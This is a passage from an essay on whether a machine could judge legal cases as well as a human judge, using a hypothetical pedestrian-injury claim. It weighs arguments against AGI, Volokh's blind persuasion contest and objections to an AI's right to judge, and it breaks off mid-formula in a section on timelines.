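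The philosopher Hilary Putnam identified the weak step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. A system that matched everything human mathematicians can prove would be enormously complicated, and nobody has shown that a person could inspect it and be sure it contained no contradiction. Experts have misjudged even much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he thought secure, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

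If the argument worked, it would limit every ordinary computer, present and future, but only on certain mathematical statements. Someone would still have to show that a judge uses the same special insight to decide whether a florist saw what she claims to have seen. The argument also would not rule out all machines. According to Guerzhoy, Penrose allows that human thought may be a kind of computation, but one that a standard computer cannot perform. Penrose suspects that it depends on quantum processes in the brain. If so, engineers who understood those processes might build a machine that used them.

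### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the mind is physical but still think AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the case from their book. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context and have no stable set of possible states. They argue that a computer runs algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that people cannot obtain adequate models of complex systems. Since human intelligence is the product of a complex system, they conclude that no computer will have it. They deny premise 4, since they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had the right model.

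The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one instance for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over a large crowd, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a single player who wins and loses equally often has their wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. In the long run, nearly every player loses almost everything while the crowd's average keeps growing.

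Machine learning depends on a similar assumption about averages. Developers measure a model's average error on past examples and use it to estimate the error on future ones, which is reliable only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this condition, so excellent results in training and testing don't guarantee good results on new cases. For example, a model that learned about reversing accidents from cases involving noisy diesel vans might have to judge one involving a nearly silent electric tricycle.

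Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can do well without one. Mrs Pell's judge also learned about accidents from older vehicles, and nobody can prove in advance that the judge will cope with this one. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation. So at least some physical systems can cope with a changing world, and they need a further reason why no artificial system could. They argue that engineers would have to model the brain, and cannot.

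Rapaport objects to that step. He argues that the book supports only the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, yet asserts that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof like Alan Turing's, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport's objection is sound, but by itself it only keeps the question open, because one could say of almost anything that future mathematics might allow it.

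Rapaport's other, stronger objection is that an intelligent machine does not have to copy a brain. It only has to perform within the range of human ability, and it can do that with an imperfect model. People also rely on incomplete models, and would be overwhelmed if they tried to take in everything. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. The comparison helps their critics, because a forecast that leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere is still good enough for a farmer to decide when to harvest.

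Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument from the brain. They think its strongest support is the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A quantum computer could then simulate a brain, since a brain is finite and changes according to physical laws. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is only a conjecture. They add that applying it to a brain would require specifying the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as their environment. Even then, they argue, the simulation would reproduce one brain's path through life but would not predict an open world.

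The point about measurement is convincing against any plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but it does not apply to training a system on examples, which requires no such measurements. The last reply sets too high a standard, since no human judge can predict an open world either. A simulated judge would be doing the job if it heard Mrs Pell's evidence through a microphone and responded as the original judge would have done.

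Their argument also has testable consequences. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) began from the premise that behaviour in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. LLMs are mathematical models that now hold long conversations, so defending the premise means arguing that these conversations are not the kind the premise is about. Rapaport quotes the book's example of how a machine would fail, which is by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. In the nine-model study of emotional intelligence, most models made the opposite error and overestimated how serious a crisis was.

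In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines will fail on test material that is truly absent from their training data. They make a fair case that many well-known scores are inflated. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a widely used programming test, SWE-bench Verified, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions. When other researchers built a version with harder tasks and private code, the leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on the older test. But 23 per cent on unseen problems is hard to explain if machines cannot cope with anything new. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the new problems still resembled old ones, but they would then have to specify how different a problem must be for their prediction to be testable.

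If their argument succeeded, it would rule out human-level performance and functional understanding by any machine, not only LLMs. They extend it to consciousness and will, which they also think are impossible to model. It would still allow machines that do limited tasks well, but it doesn't show whether judging a negligence claim is such a task.

### A proof that learning is intractable

The most precise argument for impossibility comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, in which the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim a formal proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic amount would be enough. The researchers accept for the sake of argument that thinking is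 computation, so they grant that a suitable program exists but deny that anyone could find it.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can sample as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with something a person might do in it, with no errors in the data. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, below some maximum size, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

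Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in that situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but not too quickly. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, a program choosing at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia only has to do a little better than that. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

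The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either a small, efficient program exists that predicts every label, or no small program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this task is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field.

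Suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could feed it the labelled samples, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times, and test each resulting program on fresh samples. If any program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, a perfect program almost certainly does not exist. We would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia cannot have an efficient method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and call existing systems "decoys".

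Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that Dr Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, whereas the proof applies it to samples from any source that an efficient procedure could generate, including sources with no connection to people. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method could use such structure to learn what people do, yet fail completely on labels that a cryptographic function had scrambled. It would then do what Dr Ingenia needs without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof would not reach a contradiction.

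To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would show that no efficient method can learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. The same reasoning would imply that even learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than mid-grey is intractable. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn everything, but computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

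This seems decisive against the proof in its published form. To repair it, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that behaviour fitting the description is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers doing this by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as scrambled labels. For example, people can carry out complicated algorithms, and an outsider who saw only the results might never work out the method. But people usually do such work on paper, and a learner that could see the intermediate steps would have an easier task. A repaired proof would also have to account for how some designs suit some kinds of data, as certain networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI unachievable, not that he has shown it is achievable.

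Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to point to today's impressive systems as counterexamples. They reply that such systems look human-like only in undemanding tests and make errors everywhere when researchers test them properly. In any case, test scores cannot refute the theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the theorem alone at what size the difficulty begins, or whether a file as thick as Mrs Pell's is already past that point.

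Guerzhoy later argued that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or computer science's widely believed assumption that P does not equal NP is wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no physical process could produce such creatures efficiently. It is a weaker reply to van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution did not do. Children are a closer comparison because they do learn from the behaviour around them, though evolution has prepared their brains for the task.

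A sound version of the theorem would rule out both human-like performance and functional understanding for every method that learns from behaviour. It would not rule out a machine that engineers built by measuring a brain. It might not rule out a good artificial judge either, because a machine could decide cases well while behaving quite unlike a person in other situations.

### Whether LLMs are the wrong kind of machine

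Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. He does not think such intelligence is impossible for machines, and he has proposed a different design for achieving it. His claim about LLMs is therefore compatible with every premise of the argument from the brain.

His reasoning depends on world models, internal models of how things behave that let a system predict what will happen next or what an action would cause. Guerzhoy interprets LeCun as arguing that human-level language requires a world model and that LLMs do not have one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a related argument about interventions. He distinguishes noticing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Negligence law depends on this distinction. To decide whether the missing guide caused Mrs Pell's injury, the judge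 must work out what would have happened if a guide had been standing in the lane.

A large enough network could represent a world model. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that even a simple type of network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that this shows only that suitable settings exist, not that training will find them. Guerzhoy therefore treats LeCun's claim as one about whether a system can learn a world model from text alone. Nobody has proved that it can or that it cannot. Varying the physical details of a case, such as the slope of the lane or the load in the tricycle's box, would give some evidence either way.

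If LeCun is right, improvements in LLMs will stop short of human-level performance and functional understanding, and researchers will need another method. That would make early dates less likely. But it would be hard to tell from results alone whether he is right, because developers already train their models on images as well as text, and by trial and error on tasks. If a system trained in these ways matched a good judge, LeCun could fairly say that it was no longer just a language model.

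### Possible, but at what cost and when?

None of these arguments shows that a machine with a judge's abilities is impossible. The case for possibility is not a proof either, because premises 3 and 4 rest on the lack of any known barrier, and someone may yet find one. But human judges are physical systems that already do this work, which is better evidence than we have for most unbuilt machines.

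Van Rooij and colleagues quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. A copy of a brain accurate to the last particle might break no law of nature and still require more resources than the world could ever supply. Training a machine on examples doesn't require those resources, but the argument from the brain doesn't show how many examples the machine would need, or whether enough of the right kind exist.

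We might also never understand the brain well enough to design a machine from first principles. In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue that under certain conditions nobody could explain the mind in terms of its physical parts, even if it consists of nothing else. This would hamper engineers who wanted to work from a theory of the mind. It would matter less to those who train neural networks, since they already build systems they cannot fully explain.

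People may also never build the machine. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, thought the most serious problem was that human life may end long before anyone builds such machines. A ban, a long recession, or a cheaper system that does most of what courts want could also stop the work.

The argument gives no date either. Someone who accepts all five steps can expect the machine in 2030 or in 2300.

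## Does judging take more than reaching good decisions?

If the argument from the brain succeeds, a machine could decide cases as well as a person does. Some legal scholars would still refuse to call its work judging. They think a judge must not only rule well but also reach decisions in a certain way, or be a certain kind of being. If they are right, Mrs Pell could receive a correct and well-written decision without having had a judge.

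### Volokh's contest

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) defended the opposite view with a thought experiment. Writing more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, he accepted that a program might never be able to write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. He asked what should follow if one could.

Volokh starts by looking only at output. He argues that if a program diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, doctors should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Similarly, if a system reliably writes judicial opinions (the written reasons for rulings) that we regard as sound, we should accept it as a judge, however it produces them. Rulings without reasons would not be enough for Volokh, because people trust human judges partly for their character and their oath, but could assess a machine only by its written reasons.

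The next step is a contest, which Volokh names after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten human judges decide the same ten cases. A panel of ten experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. It does not have to beat the best one, because the best judge could not hear every case. The contestants should come from the group the program would replace, so a program meant for a supreme court would compete against experienced appeal judges.

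Volokh's numbers are only illustrations, and a real contest would need more cases. Suppose the average judge persuades the panel in seven cases out of ten, while the program's true rate is six in ten. The program would still, by luck, score seven or more in about 38 per cent of ten-case contests. If it had to persuade the panel in at least 70 cases out of 100, its chance of passing would fall to about 2 per cent. The Stanford comparison of contract-law answers was blind in the way Volokh wants, but it used short answers for students rather than rulings.

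Volokh would give a successful program power in stages. It would first draft opinions to a judge's instructions, then recommend results, and finally decide cases itself. He compares the last stage to a law firm making an associate a partner. The firm stops checking every document because it has come to trust the associate's judgment. If human judges almost never had to change the program's drafts, their checking would add little and might let their own prejudices back in. But a low rate of changes could also mean that busy judges had stopped reading carefully. The blind contest is better evidence because the panel has no reason to defer to the machine.

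### Why persuasion and not correctness

On questions of law, Volokh asks whether the opinions persuade the panel, not whether they are correct, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. Experts disagree about what is fair or wise, and one expert may find several answers to the same question defensible. But each panel member can say whether an opinion led them to agree with its result. Their judgment reflects everything they care about, such as precedent, consequences or compassion, and the test works for standards as well as rules. Posner and Saran's experiments, by contrast, needed a right answer fixed in advance.

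The opinion has to persuade the panel that its result is right. Volokh would not count it as a success if a retired judge admired its legal craft but still thought the other side should have won.

He also turns persuasion into a method of deciding. Let R be the set of possible results in a case, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the program can write for result r, and P(o) the persuasiveness of an opinion o to a particular panel. The program chooses the result r in R for which

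P(M(r))

is highest. In Mrs Pell's case, it would write the best opinion it could for holding that the tricycle is a vehicle under the by-law, and the best it could for holding that it is not. If it estimated that the first would persuade 70 per cent of the panel and the second 55 per cent, it would rule that the tricycle is a vehicle. The two figures can add up to more than 100 because each is for readers who see only that opinion.

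This creates a difficulty when the writer is very good. A program that could persuade 90 per cent of readers that the tricycle is a vehicle might also persuade 88 per cent that it is not, and the two-point difference could come from a better turn of phrase. Volokh responds to worries about manipulation by arguing that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. The organisers could also guard against it by showing the panel both opinions together, since readers are harder to mislead when they have just read the best case for the other side.

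Volokh admits that the panel has limits. A court that develops a new legal rule has to predict how people will respond to it, and a panel that predicts badly will reward predictions that merely sound right. He still thinks the panel's verdict is the best measure available. Panels with different legal philosophies would also choose different programs, so for a supreme court he would be content to let politicians choose the program, as they now choose the justices.

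For questions of fact, he replaces persuasion with a test of accuracy. He would give the program and experienced judges documents and recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know what happened. Some witnesses would be lying and others honestly mistaken, and whoever found the truth most often would win. In Mrs Pell's case, a program would therefore have to pass the accuracy contest to decide whether the rider rang his bell, and the persuasion contest to decide what the by-law means.

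### Comparing machines with institutions

In *Artificially Intelligent Law*, Lawrence Solum (2019), another American law professor, extends the comparison from single judges to whole institutions. He imagines a jammed junction in a future Shanghai, where the city hands control to an AI traffic authority. The system writes the traffic rules, tells drivers about them, fines offenders and has cranes remove their vehicles. It also experiments with its own rules to find which reduce delays. Solum calls this "artificially intelligent law" and defines it as a system's ability to make legal rules, apply them, and revise them by learning from their effects. He would evaluate such a system by comparing what it can do with what human institutions do in the same role.

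Suppose a council let a system of this kind write its by-laws on reversing vehicles. Residents might object that nobody elected it. Solum would reply that legislatures already give rule-making power to unelected regulators. If the legislature's original vote makes the regulators' rules democratic, it should do the same for the system's rules. Residents might also object that nobody can see how the system arrived at a rule. Solum insists that the rules themselves be public, because secret laws violate the rule of law. But he observes that a hidden process is not unique to machines, since human legislators also make deals in private.

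A third complaint is that the system would apply its rules rigidly even when fairness called for an exception. Solum thinks this is a reasonable worry about programs that follow hand-written rules. But a system that learns might make exceptions as well as human officials do, and he doubts that officials do it very well. The models Katz and Zamir tested did not yet make exceptions as people do.

Solum says he is not arguing for such systems. His method has the more modest use of stopping critics from rejecting a machine for faults they tolerate in people. But it can set the standard too low, since the right response to secretive regulators may be to make them more open rather than to add an equally secretive machine. It also covers only what an institution does, so no list of abilities would answer someone who believes that law has to come from people.

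### Objections to ability and objections to right

Some critics of AI judges deny that a machine could understand law well enough to do the work. Others are willing to assume it could, but deny that it should be a judge. Only the first objection counts against the claim that someone could build such a machine.

People who object to a machine's right to judge are saying what we should do with a machine that can already do the work, so their objection cannot be evidence that nobody can build one. A retired judge who settles a quarrel between neighbours has no power to bind them, however good the decision, and that lack of power is not evidence of a lack of skill. A sound objection to a machine's right to judge could postpone the adoption date forever without changing the capability date, whereas a sound objection to its ability would delay the capability date or rule it out.

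Critics often say that a machine "cannot judge" whether they doubt its ability or have something other than functional understanding in mind, so the two objections can be hard to tell apart. One way to separate them is to ask whether the critic would withdraw the objection if a system handled new and altered cases as well as good judges do. If so, the objection was about ability.

### Analogies, rules and the structure of judging

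In 2001 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that computer programs could not reason as lawyers do, because legal analogies depend on values. Suppose earlier courts had applied the by-law in Mrs Pell's case to an electric milk float but not to a wheelchair. The bakery's tricycle carries goods, like the milk float, but is fairly light and slow, like the wheelchair. Somebody has to decide which similarities are important, so counting them is not enough. One lawyer might say the by-law covered the milk float because its driver could not see behind it, which would bring in a tricycle with a tall cargo box. Another might say the reason was that the milk float was heavy enough to kill. A judge choosing between these principles has to decide what the by-law ought to protect people from.

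The programs of the time gave Sunstein good reason for doubt. One of the best known was HYPO, a system from the late 1980s that argued trade-secret disputes by comparing cases. According to Joseph Avery's *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), no court used its output as the reasons for a judgment. LLMs can also propose a principle that links two cases and explain why it matters. Researchers can test whether they then stick to that principle, for example by changing the facts so that the cargo box is low enough for the rider to see over.

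Sunstein's point shows that a machine would have to make value judgments, but not that it never could. Solum briefly argues that it might, because human brains are networks of neurons that support a sense of justice, and an artificial network might acquire one too. This applies the earlier argument from the brain to values, and it has the same limits.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, make a related point about judges who ask LLMs what ordinary people mean by a word, as one did with "landscaping". Supporters hope this will replace a judge's personal choices with evidence. Pruss and Allen reply that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment. They add that taking the meaning of law from a crowd lacks democratic legitimacy. This second objection would apply even to a flawless model, because it concerns who has the right to decide what the law means.

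A different objection is that machines cannot follow rules at all. Volokh quotes Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, who drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that following a rule means taking part in the shared practices around it. People learn those practices by growing up among others who apply the rule, argue over it and correct each other. On this view, a machine can only behave as if it were following a rule, because it did not grow up that way and does not treat the rule as binding.

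Volokh answers by imagining two artificial judges. Judge Hal's programmers gave it legal rules and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents, a process that looks nothing like following a rule. If a panel finds that Robby's opinions fit the law better than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby.

Kerr and Mathen's supporters could reply that a panel sees only a sample of cases. People who share a way of life tend to agree on how a rule applies to a situation nobody foresaw, and Robby might get such cases wrong without warning. This is a serious objection to Robby's ability, and it should be tested with stranger cases. If Robby also did well on those, the only objection left would be to its right to judge, because it does not feel bound by the law.

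Some legal scholars argue that the gap between AI and judging is structural, so no amount of tuning will close it. They say a judge needs social understanding to question witnesses, legal understanding to assess the facts, and the capacity to justify the result, while an AI system produces text that resembles the product of these abilities without having any of them. They think better training makes the resemblance closer but does not bring the system closer to judging. They also argue that deciding and justifying are a single activity, because a judge who tries to write down the reasons for a ruling may find that they do not hold together and change the ruling. A system that picks a result and then composes reasons for it does not decide in this way.

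Models still mistake hesitation for lying and miss hidden emotions, which gives this objection some support. But a structural gap should persist as models improve, and some gaps have not persisted. In the car-accident experiment, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4.1. It is also hard to see why a machine could not let its reasons change its decision. Volokh's method already does this in a crude way, because the program must write the opinions before choosing a result. A better system could draft a ruling, look for the weakest step and start again if that step failed.

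The objection is stronger as an account of what people now mean by a judge. Democracies give the job to someone who understands why they are deciding as they do and who acts on behalf of the state. If that is part of the definition, a machine cannot be a judge, however skilled, unless we change the definition. We might have good reasons to keep it, but they would concern how to arrange our courts, not whether a machine could understand Mrs Pell's case.

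### The right answer on the wrong basis

The legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges while granting almost everything Volokh asks for. He imagines a world where the patterns in old texts completely determine what people write next. A "syntax monster" studies those patterns and can predict a human judge's decision word for word, so the people there dismiss the judge and let the monster decide.

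The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. Its printed opinion gives the same reasons a human judge would have given, but it actually based the ruling on which strings of characters tend to follow which others. That explains how the words got on the page but gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says the ruling lacks a "normative rationale", a basis that at least tries to justify the decision.

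1. In any legal system worth having, judges must base their decisions on normative reasons as well as reach the right results.
2. AI bases its decisions on correlations in data. Better data and faster computers make it more accurate but do not change this.
3. A correlation is not a normative reason.
4. Therefore AI cannot give valid decisions in such a system, even if its opinions are identical to a good judge's.

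He sets the standard very low. The reasons don't have to be good, and a judge who applies a rule mechanically, simply because it is the rule, meets the standard. He also doesn't rely on the Chinese room argument, since he is willing to assume that the machine understands its words and is even conscious.

Volokh thinks it is enough for a judge to give reasons that support the ruling, whether or not those reasons produced it. He points out that human judges often cannot tell why they believed a witness or used their discretion as they did. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges really had no normative reasons, this would discredit them without making machines any better. He also thinks the basis for a decision matters most where the law allows several outcomes. In such cases, the chosen outcome is right partly because it came from a process we can defend, and he does not think we can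 defend a process based on correlations.

The second step is the weakest. An LLM is trained to predict text, but that doesn't tell us how the trained network makes its predictions. To predict the end of a judgment reliably, a network might have to work out what the by-law requires, and then its answer would be based partly on the by-law. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that human reasoning depends on brain processes but is not reducible to them, whereas an algorithm is reducible to the electronics that run it. He would need to show why a network could not also reason at a higher level than its arithmetic. He also claims that all AI of this kind only predicts what people would do or approve. That does not fit systems that learn by trial and error, such as one that writes software, runs it and learns from whether it works.

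Changing the law would provide some evidence of whether a system responds to it. Suppose the council amended the by-law to cover only "motor vehicles weighing over 200 kilograms". If the system changed its ruling for the lighter tricycle, but not when someone changed only the parties' names, it would seem to be responding to the rule. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that it had only found a subtler correlation. The two sides would then disagree about what it means to act on a reason, and the system's performance in court could not settle that.

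His argument would not show that AGI is impossible, even if every step were sound. He limits it to technology that works through correlations, and sets aside an AGI with a mind of its own as science fiction. He argues that courts should refuse to use such technology even if its results were perfect, so he is objecting to the machine's right to judge.

Juries are a harder case for him, because they return verdicts without giving reasons. He considers the answer that only questions of law need a normative rationale and that statistical reasoning is suitable for questions of fact, though he does not fully commit to it. On that view, a machine could properly decide whether the rider rang his bell, but a person would have to decide whether ringing it was enough to count as reasonable care.

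### A judge who could be in the dock

In 2019 the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that a judge must be someone who could stand in the defendant's place, a condition they called role-reversibility. In a democracy, the people who apply the law also have to live under it, and a judge who sends someone to prison could in principle go to prison too. A machine has no liberty to lose, so no court could imprison it, even if it could describe perfectly what five years in a cell does to a person.

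Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is the clearest example of an objection to an AI's right to judge. As Ebrahimi Afrouzi notes, they imagine the future AI judge as an AGI, so they assume the machine whose possibility is in question. Their objection would hold however well that machine understood the law or the defendant.

The objection is strongest in criminal trials, where the judge can take away something that every human being has. It is weaker in Mrs Pell's claim. A human judge could be knocked down in a lane or sued for careless driving. But if the bakery is a company, no human judge could ever be in its position, and nobody thinks this disqualifies human judges from hearing claims against companies. Human judges may also be very unlikely ever to be in the position of the people they sentence. Defenders of the objection can reply that a judge need only be subject to the same law,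 even if the judge will probably never be accused of burglary.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi raises a similar doubt about Kerr and Mathen's claim that a judge must belong to the community being judged. He says colonial judges were able to judge communities that were not their own, so membership cannot be necessary for judging. But few people would hold up colonial courts as a model, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could use the same example to show what is wrong with judges who do not share the lives of the people before them.

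### Whether the result would still be law

Avery asks whether law could keep its authority if machines wrote it. He borrows Chalmers's distinction between the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does and the "hard" problem of why there is any experience at all. For Avery, the easy problems of AI in law include bias, accuracy and secrecy. They are difficult in practice, but we can imagine what solving them would involve. His hard problem is whether a text identical to a good judge's opinion would be law in the full sense if a machine had written it.

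Avery explains the idea with two apples that look and taste exactly alike. You recognise one as food and would not think of throwing it away, but the other produces no such response. He suggests that, without some extraordinary explanation, a reasonable observer would conclude that the second object is not an apple, because part of being an apple is to evoke those responses. He says law has a "halo", the legal philosopher Donald Regan's term for people's feeling that law has a claim to their respect. If people did not feel this about a machine's rulings, the rulings might not be law as we know it.

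The analogy is less convincing than the question. Most of us would say the second apple is still an apple and something is wrong with the person looking at it. People's responses to law also change, and they can be mistaken. People have revered the decrees of tyrants and ignored valid laws. Surveys can measure whether the public would respect a machine's decisions, but a high score would not prove that anyone ought to obey them.

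A better argument, which Avery also reports, is that deliberation among people is part of what law is. He traces this idea from Aristotle, who thought a good citizen must know both how to rule and how to be ruled, to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought law gets its legitimacy from public reasoning among those it affects. The law professor Frank Pasquale applies the idea to trials. In his view, due process means that a person hears you and has to respond to your arguments in good faith. Mrs Pell would then be entitled both to a correct ruling on the by-law and to an answer from another member of the society whose by-law it is.

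Solum's point about delegation is a partial reply. If elected representatives debated and chose to let a machine decide small injury claims, people would have deliberated about the system, though not about each case. Whether that is enough may depend on the stakes. Many people who would accept a machine's decision on a parking fine would want a person to hear them before they lost custody of a child. Volokh similarly suggests that an all-human council could review the decisions that depend most on a society's deepest values.

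Avery leaves his question open, and it doesn't count against building the machine. He imagines a text as good as a judge's and worries about what it would be worth without a human author. Courts have already begun to use machine-written text. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, said that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he knew well, and had put the result in his judgment. Nobody doubts that the judgment is law, because he checked the paragraph and took responsibility for it. It is less clear what to make of a judge who signs fifty machine-written rulings in an afternoon without reading them, since no person would have considered what the parties said.

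## If it is not near, why expect it eventually?

Many lawyers who doubt that a machine will judge cases soon still expect one to do so eventually. They rarely explain why, but the argument usually goes something like this.

1. A machine that can judge as well as a person is physically possible.
2. People have strong reasons to build one.
3. Technical progress accumulates, so researchers can start from what earlier researchers achieved.
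4. There is a great deal of time.
5. Therefore, somebody will probably build the machine eventually.

The argument from the brain supports, but does not prove, the claim that such a machine is possible. Whether anyone builds one depends on what people will want, pay for and allow.

### Optimism among lawyers

In 2023 a New York litigator, Christopher Malikschmitt, wrote on an American Bar Association blog that AI judges were "only a matter of time". Ebrahimi Afrouzi quotes him as an example of techno-optimism. Jones, an arbitrator who also sits as an international judge in Singapore, is equally confident about the technology. In *Some Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that lawyers talk too much about whether AI is ripe for use, because it "either already is or soon will be". But he argues that even a perfect AI should not replace people in the law.

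The law professor Joshua Davis is more cautious. He writes in *Robojudges* that nobody can yet build an effective robot judge and that this will probably remain true for a while. He thinks it would probably take more powerful computers, programs for natural language and possibly quantum computing. LLMs now largely meet the language requirement. Davis also asks whether AI could decide which objectives to pursue, as well as how to achieve the ones people give it. Katz and Zamir's models followed the law or did justice depending on their instructions, which suggests that AI is less advanced at choosing objectives than at handling language.

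The most developed version of the optimistic view comes from Benjamin Alarie, a tax-law professor in Toronto and co-founder of Blue J, which began by predicting how courts would decide tax disputes. In *The Path of the Law*, Alarie (2016) coined the term "legal singularity" for the end point of better data and statistical tools in law. He expected tax law to rely less on standards that courts apply after the event and more on complex rules that people can look up in advance. These rules would become steadily more complete until they specified all areas of law. He expected the gradual changes over the "coming decades" but gave no date for the end point. *Law in the future*, another preview of the legal singularity, states the premise of accumulating progress strongly, claiming that technology continues to improve "at an exponential rate".

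Alarie later wrote a book on the idea with Abdi Aidid. *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?* (Alschner, 2023), a review of the book, quotes their promise that practically any legal question will have "an instantaneous and just resolution". Rules could even vary from person to person. For example, a speed limit could depend on a driver's experience.

In Mrs Pell's case, a fully specified by-law might settle whether this tricycle, with this load, needed a guide in this lane at dusk, so nobody would have to argue about the word "vehicle". Somebody would still have to decide whether the rider rang his bell and how badly the accident had frightened her. The legal singularity could therefore arrive without a machine that can try her case. Somebody would also have to decide how much to protect pedestrians before the rule could be written. Markou (2026) argues in *Engineered Autopoiesis* that discretion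 would move into choices about data, thresholds and exceptions rather than disappear.

Markou also disputes the evidence that the legal singularity is feasible. Aidid and Alarie rely on models that predict outcomes under one US tax doctrine with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Markou accepts that machine learning can imitate how courts correct past errors, but he denies that this enables it to extend a precedent to a new kind of situation, as courts do. He thinks these are different operations and that progress on one will not produce the other. This is a strong objection to programs that only predict outcomes from past cases. An LLM, by contrast, can apply a ruling issued yesterday if the ruling is included in its instructions, although researchers have hardly tested how well LLMs extend precedents to new questions. Alschner raises a simpler problem, that a program which classifies four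 workers out of five correctly gives a probability, whereas the legal singularity is supposed to provide certainty.

Alarie has softened the claim himself. According to *Ben Alarie*, a profile published with a podcast interview, he thinks the law will never become fully predictable but can move a long way in that direction. *Superjustice*, a 2026 book by Becher and Alarie, proposes a hybrid of human and AI justice. Yet Torres (2026), in *Data-Driven Decisions in the Courtroom (with Benjamin Alarie)*, still introduces the legal singularity as something AI "could eventually" bring about. The legal singularity has no predicted date ten years after Alarie coined the term.

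### Putting numbers on "eventually"

"Not soon" and "probably eventually" may sound inconsistent, but a simple model shows that they are not. Let p be the probability that the machine never comes, for whatever reason. If it does come, suppose that the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that the machine arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The probability that the machine exists by year t is then

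(1 − p)(1 − e^(−ht))

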